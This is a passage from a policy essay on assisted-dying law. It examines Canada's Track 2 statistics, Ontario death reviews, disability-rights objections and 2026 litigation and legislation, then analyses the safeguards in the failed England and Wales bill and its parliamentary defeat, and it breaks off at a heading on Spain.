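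Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), which covers 2024, sets out the additional rules for Track 2, the route for people who are not near death. At least 90 clear days must pass between the start of the first assessment and the death. Assessors are supposed to use this time to find out what is causing the suffering and whether anything else would help, whereas Oregon's 15 days are only a waiting period. They can shorten the 90 days if both think the applicant is about to lose capacity, and they waived the period for 50 people in 2024. The median time from request to death was 118 days.

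One of the two assessors must have expertise in the condition that causes the suffering, or they must consult someone who does. In 77.4 per cent of cases, at least one assessor already had that expertise. But it is expertise in a disease, and a neurologist who knows multiple sclerosis well may not know which agency pays for a night-time carer. The law does not require anyone on the case to know that.

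Assessors must also tell the applicant about ways to relieve the suffering, including, where appropriate, counselling, mental health and disability support, community services and palliative care. They must offer consultations with the professionals who provide these services. They must then be satisfied that the applicant has seriously considered the options that are reasonably available.

### Hearing about a service and getting it

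These rules do not oblige anyone to provide the service. Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis asks to die mainly because she can't leave her third-floor flat. Her assessor tells her about accessible housing and arranges a meeting with the housing agency, which puts her on a three-year waiting list. By day 91 she has heard about the help, consulted a professional and thought seriously about it, but she still can't leave her flat. Because she only has to consider what is reasonably available, the less her province offers, the easier it is for her to qualify for an assisted death.

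Canada's division of powers makes this hard to fix. Parliament writes the criminal law, but the provinces run health care and most social services. Parliament can therefore require a conversation about home care before a lawful assisted death, but it can't use the Criminal Code to provide that care.

Legislators could refuse an assisted death to anyone waiting for a service. France's draft decree comes close to this for palliative care. Under such a rule, a disabled person waiting for a flat would have neither the flat nor the death they asked for. A province could instead put people under assessment for assisted death at the top of its housing list. That would help them, but it would also give everyone else on the list a reason to ask for death. Supplying enough flats and carers for everybody would avoid both problems, but it would cost far more than either policy.

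The required conversations seem to help some people. In 2024, 692 people across both tracks withdrew their requests, and 315 of them had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, most often medication. On Track 2, assessors offered or discussed medication in 597 of the 732 cases that ended in an assisted death, health care services in 415, and treatments such as physiotherapy in 310. These were the three most common kinds of help, so any other kind, including help with housing or money, came up in fewer than half of the cases. The remaining patients may not have needed such help, or clinicians may mostly discuss what they can provide themselves.

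### The 2024 figures

| | Track 1: death reasonably foreseeable | Track 2: death not reasonably foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted deaths | 15,767 | 732 |
| Median age | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Women | 47.8% | 56.7% |
| Described themselves as disabled | 31.6% | 61.5% |
| Lived alone | 32.5% | 41.7% |
| Isolation or loneliness among the sources of suffering | 21.9% | 44.7% |
| Felt they were a burden | 48.4% | 50.3% |
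| Received disability support services | 32.0% | 45.5% |
| Received palliative care | 76.4% | 23.2% |
| Median days from request to death | 15 | 118 |

Track 2 accounts for 4.4 per cent of Canada's assisted deaths, but it has grown from 224 deaths in 2021 to 732 in 2024.

Inclusion Canada, a national organisation for people with intellectual disabilities and their families, argues that only disabled people can qualify for Track 2. The 61.5 per cent in the table does not contradict this, because it counts only people who described themselves as disabled. Assessors reported that 87.7 per cent of people on Track 2 could no longer manage most everyday activities, such as washing or handling their own medication, or had become much less able to, so nearly all of them were disabled by an ordinary definition.

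The typical person on Track 2 was in her seventies and had a disabling illness that began late in life. Among the 437 people who described themselves as disabled, the median time since the disability began was five years. Critics worry most about younger people and those with lifelong disabilities. Twenty-one of the 437 were under 45, and roughly 80 had lived with their disability for twenty years or more.

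The figure for loneliness has drawn the most attention. Health Canada answers that loneliness was never anyone's only source of suffering, and that lonely people on Track 2 had more sources of suffering on average than others on Track 2, 7.1 against 5.8. That comparison shows very little, because loneliness is one of the sources counted, and without it the difference shrinks to 0.3. A person with six sources of suffering might also drop the request if one were relieved, and the figures don't show how many of the lonely people would have done so.

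Evidence about poverty is mixed. Of people on Track 2, 28.3 per cent lived in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, against 27.1 per cent of all Canadians who died of natural causes. The gap was larger for unstable neighbourhoods, meaning those with many renters, people living alone and frequent moves. The least stable fifth was home to 37.3 per cent of people on Track 2, against 28.2 per cent of those who died of natural causes. *Lessons from Canada on assisted dying* (Simmonds, 2026) points out that these neighbourhood figures do not show an individual's income, housing or reasons for asking to die.

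Official figures on unmet need for disability support are incomplete. Across both tracks, practitioners reported that 163 people needed disability support services and did not receive them, and that the services were accessible to 149 of these people. (Health Canada gives the 163 as 0.1 per cent of assisted deaths, but 163 out of 16,499 is 1.0 per cent.) For another 2,802 people, or 17 per cent, the practitioner did not know whether they needed such services. Health Canada does not give a separate figure for unmet need on Track 2, where it would matter most, because some of the numbers are small enough to identify people. The figures also count someone who needs ten hours of home care a day and gets two as having received the service.

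Canada, unlike Oregon, publishes the number of requests that assessors reject as not voluntary. In 2024, they rejected 45 requests at least partly for this reason, about 0.2 per cent of all requests, and nine of the 45 were on Track 2. This is probably an undercount even of the pressure that assessors noticed, since they can stop as soon as an applicant fails any one criterion. They may also miss a good deal of pressure. In 12.6 per cent of Track 2 deaths, the practitioner used a single source of information to decide that the request was voluntary. In most of these cases the source was presumably the applicant, and an applicant threatened by a relative might be too frightened to say so.

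Assessors found 26 per cent of Track 2 requests ineligible, against 3 per cent on Track 1, usually because the person's decline was not advanced enough or the condition was not incurable. Most practitioners who provided Track 2 deaths did so only once in the year. Critics can fairly worry that these practitioners had little practice with the hardest assessments, though supporters can point out that the deaths were not concentrated among a few enthusiasts.

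It is difficult to tell from these figures how many people the procedure blocks, because Health Canada counts a request only once it ends in an assisted death, a refusal, a withdrawal or a death from another cause. A dying person who can't find an assessor is counted when the illness kills them, but someone on Track 2 who can't find one may live for another twenty years without being counted.

### Three deaths that an Ontario committee reviewed

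Individual cases show what an assessor faces better than the national totals do. In 2024 Ontario's chief coroner set up the MAiD Death Review Committee to examine selected deaths from the records. Its members come from fields such as medicine, law, ethics and social work. Simmonds notes that the committee chose three Track 2 deaths because they raised questions about social vulnerability, and stressed that they were not representative. Two of the cases below come from the committee's report on those deaths, and the last from its report on complex medical conditions. Both reports omit the people's names.

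A man in his forties had inflammatory bowel disease, a history of mental illness, and problems with alcohol and opioids. He had no job, saw few people, and depended on his family for housing and money. During a mental health assessment, a psychiatrist asked whether he knew about assisted dying and gave him information about it. The records did not show that anyone had offered him treatment for addiction. The clinician who provided the assisted death also drove him to the place where it happened.

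Some members of the committee were alarmed that a psychiatrist had raised the subject with a man in his position. Many Canadian providers think instead that doctors should tell patients about every lawful option, because those who don't know they can ask will otherwise miss out. New Zealand forbids health professionals to bring it up first, but Canada's federal law does not. Such a ban would protect a man like this one and do fairly little harm to others, since someone with a settled wish to die can usually raise the subject without help. The lift is harder to judge, because it may have been a kindness to a man with no transport, but it also makes it awkward to change one's mind on the way.

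A woman in her fifties had severe sensitivity to chemicals and a history of depression and suicidal thoughts. She could not find housing that her condition allowed her to live in, and the resulting isolation contributed greatly to her request for an assisted death. Committee members disagreed about how much the housing should have counted. On one view, she had a medical condition that met the criteria, she had tried what was available, and the assessors could not supply housing. On the other, suitable housing was a way of relieving her suffering, so nobody could call the suffering irremediable until someone had made a serious attempt to get it for her.

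The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the 90 days. Awkwardly, though, it means she would have qualified if the authorities had tried hard and failed, but if they had never tried, she would have had to go on living in the same conditions while she waited for them to start.

The other man, in his late forties, became steadily less able to function after COVID-19 vaccinations. Several specialists could not agree on a diagnosis. He had a history of depression and trauma, and psychiatrists considered whether a mental disorder explained his symptoms. His assessors concluded that the most reasonable diagnosis was a severe post-vaccine syndrome, though a post-mortem found no physical cause. The committee disagreed about whether his condition was incurable. Some members doubted that anyone could predict the course of such a little-recognised illness, while others gave more weight to how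 long he had suffered and how many treatments he had tried. If the illness was psychiatric, Canadian law should have excluded him from assisted dying.

In all three cases the committee was reading files on people who had already died, so it could only advise other clinicians. It also cannot find cases where assessors wrongly turned an applicant away, because coroners have no files on people who are still alive.

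### The double-standard argument

Disability-rights critics object to Track 2 even where assessors follow every rule. Two widowers might both live alone in poor housing and have wanted to die for two years, but one uses a wheelchair because of a spinal condition that is slowly getting worse. If the man who can walk tells his doctor that he wants to die, the doctor will try to stop him and may have him detained in hospital. If the man who uses a wheelchair says the same thing, his doctor can refer him to somebody who will help him die. Because the men's grief, housing and wishes are alike, the critics conclude that the law treats the second man's disability as what makes his death reasonable.

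Diane Coleman, who founded the American disability-rights group Not Dead Yet, described this double standard in the *Disability and Health Journal* in 2010. She objected to laws like Oregon's, whose supporters can reply that everyone who qualifies is dying. Supporters of Track 2 cannot give that reply. Krista Carr, the chief executive of Inclusion Canada, asks in *Canada's MAiD expansion is failing people with disabilities* why disabled people are not entitled to the same suicide prevention as everybody else. She also argues that many people who seek an assisted death are suffering from poverty, insecure housing or isolation, and that the state should not answer these social failures with death.

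Critics argue that the law publicly divides lives into those worth saving and those it is understandable to end, and that doctors, relatives and disabled people themselves come to accept this division. Their argument does not depend on anyone having threatened an applicant. Capital FM's *Canada suspends plans to expand assisted dying to people with mental illness* reports that disability groups know of cases in which someone offered assisted dying to a disabled person who had not asked for it. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that having the option can burden even people who turn it down.

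In March 2025 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors a treaty that Canada has ratified, largely agreed with the critics. It found that Track 2 rests on a negative view of disabled people's lives and treats suffering as part of disability, when inequality and discrimination cause or worsen much of that suffering. The committee called on Canada to repeal Track 2 and invest in support for disabled people. Its findings do not bind Canadian courts. In June 2026 the health minister, Marjorie Michel, said the government had no plans to change the existing law, CityNews reported.

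Supporters reply to the double-standard argument that the two men are treated differently for reasons other than disability. The man in the wheelchair has to show an incurable condition, advanced decline, and suffering that nobody can relieve in a way he accepts. Most disabled people meet none of these requirements or do not want to die. Doctors intervene with the other man because grief usually eases, and a crisis on a bad night is different from a request that has lasted through at least 90 days of assessment.

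This explains a good deal, but not everything. Some grief never eases, yet the man who can walk will be refused however long he waits and however carefully he explains himself, so the medical condition itself must account for part of the difference. A supporter could accept this and say that his claim deserves a hearing too. The law could treat the two men equally by either refusing both or accepting both, so a critic needs a further reason for refusing. The most likely one is that the wish to die comes from conditions the state could change.

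### Choosing to die in unjust conditions

Downie and the bioethicist Udo Schuklenk argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021 that problems with the social determinants of health, such as income and housing, could not justify denying assisted dying to disabled or mentally ill people who are capable of deciding. They reasoned that a poor person with capacity is still the one who must live her life, and that refusing her request does nothing about her poverty. In their view, withholding assisted dying until society is fair would leave the people society has already failed to suffer in the meantime.

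A person can have capacity and still be under pressure, so the argument cannot rest on capacity alone. Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin, philosophers at the University of Toronto, address this more directly in *Choosing death in unjust conditions*, published in the same journal in 2023. They define unjust circumstances as those in which people lack real access to options they are entitled to, and they grant that some applicants would choose otherwise if conditions were fairer. They consider three ways injustice might undermine a person's autonomy: by narrowing her options, teaching her to accept a low view of her own worth, or destroying her hope. Any of these might happen to a particular applicant, but in their view none of them shows that everyone who chooses death in unjust conditions has lost her autonomy.

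Wiebe and Mullin argue that disabled people who are not near death should have access to assisted dying if their choice is autonomous. They argue this on grounds of harm reduction, since refusing access would not relieve the suffering.

Critics can object that harm reduction normally keeps people alive until things improve. A needle exchange leaves a drug user the chance to recover next year, but an assisted death does not. This objection is strong if help is likely to come, as it might for a woman who needs a flat, but much weaker for someone who has waited ten years for care that no government intends to fund. A state that can lawfully end the lives of people it has neglected may also have less incentive to stop neglecting them. Nobody has good evidence on whether Track 2 has had this effect, and Canada's disability support was not generous before 2021 either.

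Some disabled people reject this protection. Truchon and Gladu went to court because they thought the old limit demeaned them, and better home care would not have given Truchon back the use of his arm. Attributing his wish to discrimination would overrule a disabled man's account of his own life, and disability-rights advocates have good reason to object when doctors do that. Kerri Froc, a law professor at the University of New Brunswick, told CityNews that she would want the option for herself, but not "on the backs of people with disabilities".

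The interests of Truchon and the woman who could not find a flat conflict. Repealing Track 2 would deny him an assisted death and might well save her. A narrower reform would keep the track but require someone with authority over housing and care to report, before the death, on what the applicant needed and what the province had offered. The report would not produce a flat, but it would identify who had failed to provide one.

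### The courts and Parliament in late 2026

In 2024, Inclusion Canada and its allies brought their Charter challenge to Track 2 in an Ontario court. They rely on the rights to life and equality, which were also the basis for the Truchon decision that led to Track 2. Froc thinks there is "a serious case to be made" that the current law violates disabled people's rights under sections 7 and 15. The court had not yet ruled in June 2026.

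Another Ontario case seeks to widen access. When Parliament created Track 2, it excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness, at first for two years, and it has since extended the exclusion twice. Claire Brosseau, a 49-year-old from Toronto who has had treatment for bipolar disorder, an eating disorder, substance use and post-traumatic stress, is challenging the exclusion with the campaign group Dying With Dignity Canada. Two assessors have found that she meets the other criteria, according to the group's *Claire Elyse Brosseau to seek emergency relief to receive MAID* (2026).

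In September 2026 a judge refused Brosseau a personal exemption but ordered the government to respond to her wider challenge, and told both sides to schedule the next steps within 14 days. Brosseau responded that governments were denying mentally ill Canadians the rights and autonomy that everyone else has (Alberga, 2026, *Ontario court denies Toronto woman's motion to apply for MAID*).

Sean Fraser, the justice minister, announced on 7 October that the federal government would keep the exclusion for people whose only condition is a mental illness. CityNews' *Inclusion groups sign open letter calling on Ottawa to halt MAID* (2026) reports that 90 disability and mental health organisations had asked in May for the exclusion to become permanent. In June, a parliamentary committee recommended extending it indefinitely. Dying With Dignity Canada complained that the committee had favoured opponents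 as witnesses and declined to hear from people with mental disorders who wanted access, according to Global News' *Canada won't expand MAID for mental illness alone, minister says*.

One of Fraser's reasons was that doctors don't agree on when a mental illness is irremediable. Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, says that diagnoses change and that assessors find it very hard to predict who will recover. Tim Holland, a doctor who provides assisted deaths, replies that the judgement is also difficult in physical illness, but possible in both. CityNews interviewed both men for *'A stab in the back'* (2026), along with Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia who has lived with mental illness for more than fifty years and has seen over twenty psychiatrists. Sockalingam's point is a good reason for caution about a patient five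 years into an illness, but it is less convincing for someone with Marr's history.

Fraser's other reason was that people who can't get mental health care might turn to assisted dying instead. Critics of Track 2 make the same argument about home care and housing. The government accepts this argument as a reason to exclude mentally ill people, but leaves Track 2 open to physically disabled people who can't get those services. Decline in a physical illness is often easier to predict, and ministers could cite this to answer the worry about prognosis, but it doesn't address the worry about missing services.

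The government's bill, C-41, would make the exclusion indefinite. It would also let provinces allow advance directives (called advance requests in Canada) for people with illnesses such as dementia. According to Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*, two assessors would have to find that a person who had lost capacity was suffering intolerably, and uncertainty about consent would trigger a 30-day pause. Fraser said that a patient who had become content with life would not qualify. Inclusion Canada (2026) welcomed the decision on mental illness but urged Parliament to reject advance requests, because the person could not consent when the time came.

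Horizon Weekly's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026) reports that the bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 17 November by 225 votes to 89. All the votes against came from Conservatives, and those who explained their votes mostly objected to advance requests, so the result is a poor measure of opinion on assisted dying for mental illness. Unless both houses pass the bill before 17 March 2027, or Parliament extends the exclusion some other way, the exclusion will lapse on that date and people like Marr and Brosseau will be able to apply.

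## England and Wales and a panel to approve each death

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill for England and Wales would have required a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker to agree to every assisted death after two doctors had approved it. This panel would have met patients while they were alive, whereas Ontario's review committee, which has a similar mix of professions, reads the files of people who have already died. The House of Commons passed the bill in 2025 but rejected a nearly identical one in September 2026, so nobody has tried the design. It is meant to do more than Oregon's or Canada's law to catch coercion before the death.

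### From the first request to the last check

The version of the *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* that MPs sent to the House of Lords in 2025 would have covered adults whose illness could reasonably be expected to kill them within six months. A disability or mental disorder alone would not have qualified anyone, so the bill had no equivalent of Canada's Track 2.

The patient would first discuss her prognosis, treatment and palliative care with a doctor. She would then sign a declaration in front of the coordinating doctor, who runs the process, and one other witness. That witness could not be a relative or anyone who expected to gain from her death. Oregon applies that rule to only one of its two witnesses.

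The coordinating doctor would examine the patient and her records. He would have to be satisfied that she was terminally ill and had capacity, that her wish to die was clear, settled and informed, and that nobody had coerced or pressured her. At least seven days later, an independent doctor would consider the same questions. The second doctor could not be someone who had treated her for the illness or who worked in the same practice or team as the first. If the second doctor turned her down, she could ask for one further opinion.

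If both doctors approved, the case would go to the Voluntary Assisted Dying Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge appointed by the prime minister, who would pass it to a review panel. Once the panel approved, the patient would wait another 14 days, or 48 hours if her doctor expected her to die within a month, and then sign a second declaration. The seven-day wait had no such exception, so a patient with a week to live could not have completed the procedure.

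At the end, the coordinating doctor would bring the medication, check again that the patient had capacity and was acting voluntarily, and stay nearby until she had died or decided against it, in which case he would take the medication away. These steps would have closed the gap that Oregon's law leaves after the prescription. Like Oregon's law, though, the bill required the patient to perform the final act herself.

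The Department of Health and Social Care and Ministry of Justice's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), a memorandum on whether the second bill was compatible with human rights law, lists five points at which someone would have to assess the patient's capacity. The bill's text also requires a judgement about voluntariness at each. The assessors would have used the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which presumes that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Parliament included that presumption to stop doctors and relatives from taking decisions away from people too easily. When the decision is to die, a critic can reasonably ask for positive proof of capacity. The departments reply that doctors and judges already know the existing test, and that a special one for assisted dying could lead to mistakes.

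The bill would also have created new crimes. Anyone who used dishonesty, coercion or pressure to get a person to sign a declaration, or to keep her from cancelling one, could have gone to prison for up to 14 years. Inducing someone to take the medication would have carried a maximum sentence of life. A relative who bullied a patient into cancelling would not have committed either offence, but a relative who hid or destroyed her declaration could have received up to five years.

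### What the panel could ask and refuse

Kim Leadbeater, the Labour MP who brought the first bill, originally wanted a High Court judge to approve each death. A Commons committee replaced the judge with the panel in 2025. Some opponents saw this as the loss of the bill's strongest safeguard, while Leadbeater argued that a psychiatrist and a social worker would add expertise that a judge lacks. Under her first version, the judge had to hear from a doctor but could decide without hearing from the patient. The panel would have had to hear from at least one of the doctors and, except in exceptional circumstances, from the patient.

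The lawyer, who would have to be a King's Counsel or have sat as a senior judge, would chair the panel. Its members could question the patient and both doctors, hear from anyone else, and ask people with relevant knowledge for reports. They would check that the doctors had followed the procedure, then judge for themselves whether the patient was terminally ill, capable of making the decision, settled in her wish to die and free from pressure. They would have to refuse unless they were satisfied on every point. A single vote against or abstention would count as a refusal.

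If the panel refused a patient, she could ask the commissioner to send her case to a new panel on the ground that the decision was irrational, procedurally unfair or wrong in law. She could not simply argue that the panel had misjudged her. If this failed, she could ask the High Court for judicial review. The bill gave no matching right to a daughter who believed a panel had wrongly approved her mother's death. If the daughter knew about the request, she could write to the panel before it decided, and the panel could choose whether to hear her.

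The bill lacked some of the simplest protections. No clause on the assessments or the panel required anyone to see the patient alone, or to ask her why she wanted to die. The hearing could take place by video link, so a controlling husband might sit out of view of the camera. Panels would sit in public unless the patient asked for privacy and the chair agreed, and few people would mention a threat from a relative at a public hearing. The panel also had no power to summon witnesses. A competent panel would probably ask to speak to the patient privately anyway, but the bill could have required it.

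The bill's test was whether "any other person" had coerced or pressured the patient, so it did not cover structural pressure. If a dying woman asked for an assisted death because she could not get a night-time carer, the panel might have noticed, especially its social worker, but it could not have refused her for that reason. Belgian law requires that a request not result from "external pressure", which the Department of Health and Social Care and Ministry of Justice concede is arguably wider, though they call the difference minimal. The difference could matter a good deal if a panel read "external pressure" to include poverty or missing care. The panel could then stop a death that decent care would have prevented. But it could also turn down poor patients whose wish to die had little to do with money, a risk that a rich patient with the same illness would not face.

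The bill would have required ministers to set up a system of independent advocates for people with a learning disability, a mental disorder or autism, and for others who might struggle to follow the process. The commissioner would have appointed a disability advisory board to report on how the law affected disabled people. The coordinating doctor would have needed training in how to adapt an assessment for autistic people and people with a learning disability. The bill did not list that training for the independent doctor, whose job was to catch the coordinating doctor's mistakes.

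After each death, the doctor would also have recorded whether the person had a disability other than the terminal illness, which Oregon's records do not show.

### How well assessors notice coercion

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person dominates another, for instance by cutting them off from friends, watching their phone or controlling their money. It has been a crime between partners or family members in England and Wales since 2015. The bill required both doctors and all panel members to have training on coercive control.

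There is good evidence that training helps doctors with the related task of identifying domestic abuse. In a trial published in the *Lancet* in 2011, Gene Feder and colleagues randomly chose general practices in London and Bristol to receive training on domestic violence, prompts in their computer records, and a specialist advocate they could refer patients to. Over a year, the 24 trained practices recorded 641 disclosures of abuse and made 223 referrals to the advocates, while the 24 untrained practices recorded 236 disclosures and made 12 referrals. Doctors in the untrained practices had evidently been missing a lot of abuse that patients would have disclosed if asked.

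The trial is only a partial guide to assisted dying. The researchers could not count women who kept quiet even when a trained doctor asked. Women in the trial could also return to the same practice many times, and their doctors could offer them an advocate's help. A dying man who relies on his son to wash and feed him may reasonably doubt that speaking up would improve the weeks he has left. Training assessors will achieve more if they can also arrange another carer the same day.

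*Under the Radar*, a 2011 study of New York State, compared what older people told interviewers about abuse with the cases known to agencies. It estimated that about 24 cases occurred for every one that reached an agency. An assessor who meets the patient and has a duty to ask about abuse should detect a larger share of cases than an agency that waits for reports, though nobody knows how much larger.

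Australia has the most experience with compulsory training for assisted dying. In Victoria, where the law took effect in 2019, doctors have to complete an online course of about six hours before they can assess anyone. It covers the legal criteria, capacity and the warning signs of coercion, so every assessor has at least thought about the problem. But a doctor can learn the warning signs and still fail to react when a patient's son answers the questions for her. Health departments could measure how often assessors miss pressure by sending them actors with a scripted story and counting how many assessors notice, as medical researchers have done for other conditions.

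Without such tests, it's hard to tell from the number of rejected requests how common pressure is or how often assessors catch it. Canadian assessors turned down about 0.2 per cent of requests in 2024 at least partly because they were not voluntary. If assessors catch 60 per cent of pressured requests, this means that about one request in 300 comes from pressure. If one request in 20 comes from pressure, assessors catch only 4 per cent of those requests. A supporter could believe the first account and a critic the second, and the Canadian figure would be consistent with either.

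### What a second checker adds

The bill relied on repeated checks, and their effect would have depended on whether the checkers made different mistakes. Suppose again that there are 1,000 requests, 50 of them made under pressure, but that in this invented case one doctor stops 60 per cent of the pressured requests and wrongly stops 4 per cent of the others.

| Who checks | Pressured requests missed | Free requests wrongly stopped |
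|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 20 | 38 |
| A second doctor who repeats the first one's errors | 20 | 38 |
| A second, fully independent doctor with a veto | 8 | about 74 |
| The same, with a further opinion for anyone the second doctor refuses | about 13 | about 39 |

The independent second doctor catches 12 of the 20 pressured people whom the first doctor missed, but wrongly stops about 36 of the 912 free requests that the first doctor approved. A second doctor who approves exactly the same requests as the first adds no protection and still makes every patient wait.

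Real doctors would fall somewhere between these two. Under the bill, the second doctor had to reach her own judgement, but she would know that a colleague had already approved the request. She would probably read the same records and, more importantly, talk to the same patient. If the patient has rehearsed an answer because he is afraid of his son, both doctors will hear it. A checker with a different source of information would help more than another doctor with the same one. The bill let doctors question the professionals who had recently cared for the patient, and a district nurse who has been in the house every week may know what the patient won't say. But doctors had to do this only if they considered it appropriate.

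The last row of the table shows the effect of the bill's rule on further opinions if everyone the second doctor refused asked for one. A fully independent third doctor would approve about 35 people who had asked freely and about five who were under pressure. That seems a fairly good trade, although someone who puts great weight on each wrongful death could reject it. The third doctor would also have to receive the second doctor's reasons for refusing, which would make him less independent but perhaps more accurate, since he would know what to look for.

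The panel's voting rule matters even more. Imagine that three panel members with the same error rates judged all 1,000 requests separately. If a majority decided, they would miss about 18 pressured requests and wrongly stop about four free ones. If any one member could refuse a request, as the bill proposed, they would miss about three and wrongly stop about 110. In practice the members would hear the same evidence and discuss it, so the results of the two rules would differ less, but a single veto would still catch more pressured requests and block more free ones. It is odd that the September debate centred on whether the bill had enough safeguards when its voting rule was about as strict as a panel can have.

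### Approval before the death or review afterwards

| | Who examines the case | When | Do they hear the patient? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, under the bill | A lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker | Before | Yes, with rare exceptions | Refuse |
| Victoria, under its 2017 act | Health department officials | Before | No | Refuse a permit |
| Netherlands | A regional committee with a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist | After | No | Refer the doctor to prosecutors |
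| Belgium | A federal commission that includes doctors and lawyers | After | No | Refer the case to prosecutors |

Victoria's act also required a check before the death, but a much lighter one. After two doctors had approved a patient, the coordinating doctor applied to the health department for a permit. Officials reviewed the paperwork, normally within three business days, and could refuse if the doctors had missed a step. A separate board reviewed cases afterwards. Officials who read forms can find a missing signature or an assessment by a doctor without the right training, but they are very unlikely to discover that a son dictated the request. So Victoria's permit mostly guards against careless doctors, and it delays patients by days instead of weeks.

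In the Netherlands and Belgium, an independent doctor examines the case before the death, and the committees read the reports later. Such a committee protects patients mainly by influencing doctors, so it has to be independent of them.

In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Belgium had violated the right to life, both because its procedure for reviewing euthanasia deaths did not guarantee an independent review and because a criminal investigation had taken too long. The case concerned a woman with long-standing depression who died by euthanasia in 2012. Her son learned of it the next day, and the investigation began after he complained. The doctor who performed the euthanasia co-chaired the federal commission that reviewed it. The commission ordinarily read a report without names and looked up the identities only if it had doubts. A member who recognised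 his own case could stay silent during the discussion, but the law did not require him to withdraw.

The court did not object in principle to Belgium's reliance on review after death. It also accepted the conditions that Belgian law imposed before death, and found no violation in how the doctors had applied them to this woman. British ministers could therefore use the judgment to support the bill. The Department of Health and Social Care and the Ministry of Justice quote the court's demand for "appropriate and adequate safeguards to prevent abuse", and conclude that the bill's combination of checks would meet it.

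The bill had a milder version of the Belgian problem. It would not have put doctors in charge of reviewing their own cases, but the commissioner would have chosen the pool of panel members, decided whether refused patients got a new panel, and written the annual report on how well the system worked. Having appointed the panels, the commissioner would have had an obvious reason to report that they were doing well.

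The bill's safeguards were weakest after a death. Coroners in England and Wales must investigate unnatural deaths, but the bill excluded lawful assisted deaths from that category. An independent medical examiner would still have confirmed the cause of each death, and anyone with concerns could have alerted a coroner. The two departments acknowledge that the bill gave the state no duty and no new powers to investigate whether someone had been pressured into dying. If the only person who knew about the pressure was a son who had applied it, nobody would have raised a concern.

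A legislature could require review both before and after death. Review after death can show how often panels make mistakes, provided that investigators do more than reread the file. They could take a random sample of approved deaths each year and interview the relatives, carers and nurses separately. This would not delay any patient, and over time it might replace invented error rates like those above with measured ones.

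### How the bill failed

Leadbeater's bill passed its first Commons vote in November 2024 by 330 votes to 275, according to My Death, My Decision, a group that campaigns for assisted dying. It passed its final Commons vote on 20 June 2025 by 314 to 291 (Beyond the Vote, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, 2025). Members of the unelected House of Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments (The Straits Times, *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*). Peers were still debating the bill on 24 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*, 2026), and the parliamentary session ended before they finished.

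Supporters blame deliberate delay. Humanists UK's *Lauren Edwards MP's Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* accuses a minority of peers of an undemocratic filibuster. Christianity Daily's *UK MPs Reverse Course, Reject Assisted Suicide Bill in House of Commons* describes peers who doubted that the safeguards were sufficient. Some of them probably did have such doubts, but an amendment takes up the same amount of time whether or not its sponsor is sincere.

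Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, introduced the second bill on 17 June 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *Assisted dying Bill returns to Parliament* (2026). She had a tactical reason to keep the text almost unchanged. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can sometimes pass a bill without the Lords' consent, but only if MPs approve essentially the same bill in two successive sessions. This discouraged supporters from fixing weaknesses that a year of scrutiny had exposed. An MP who liked the principle but wanted a change, such as a guaranteed private interview with every patient, had little chance of getting it.

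On 11 September 2026, after more than four hours of debate, MPs rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. The government was neutral, and MPs had a free vote. Compared with June 2025, the vote against fell by five and the vote in favour fell by 44. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, writes that more than fifty Labour MPs did not vote, up from around twenty in each earlier vote. He supports the bill and thinks it failed mainly because of these absences. The totals are consistent with this, though they don't show how many MPs switched sides in each direction. Janet Daby, a Labour MP who had supported the first bill, told the Commons that her conscience had not been at peace since, and that she could not vote for it again.

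Opponents argued that the bill would expose vulnerable people to coercion and did too little to protect disabled people. Some also feared that patients would choose death because they felt like a burden, which the bill's test would have caught only if another person had pressured them. The Royal College of Psychiatrists thought that the bill left too many questions open about protecting people with mental illness. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, said that when he has to judge whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). If other doctors do no better, a six-month limit would admit some patients who have years to live and exclude some who have only weeks.

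The state of care was another reason to oppose the bill. Ashley Dalton, an MP who is terminally ill, voted against it and called on the government to fix social and palliative care, according to Nation.Cymru's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, abstained, but had said palliative care funding should come first. The argument has force for patients whose pain better care would relieve, but less for people like the mother of Claire Hazelgrove, a Labour MP who spoke for the bill. Hazelgrove said her mother had received good palliative care but still had bouts of excruciating pain. Her mother ended her life alone at 61, having kept her plans from her family because the law forbade them to help.

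Hilary Benn, who also spoke in favour, said that many others die alone without any of the bill's safeguards. This is probably the best reply to the charge that the bill was unsafe, because existing law provides no check, before a person ends her life or travels to Switzerland for an assisted death, on whether a relative has pressured her. Police and prosecutors may investigate a helper afterwards. An opponent can answer that the current ban keeps the number of such deaths low, and that a legal service would attract people who would never have considered an assisted death. The argument then depends on how many more people would ask and how many of them the panel would misjudge, and neither side has reliable numbers.

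Either a backbench MP or the government could introduce another bill, according to Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Falls At Second Reading*. Edwards warned before the vote that defeat might keep the issue out of Parliament for a decade, and the head of CARE, a Christian group that opposed her, thinks another attempt before the next election is highly unlikely. A new bill would have to start from the beginning and could not rely on the Parliament Acts to get past the Lords. Its sponsor would have no tactical reason to keep the old text unchanged, and could add the private interview or change the panel's voting rule.

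## Spain and a father's lawsuit against an approved request

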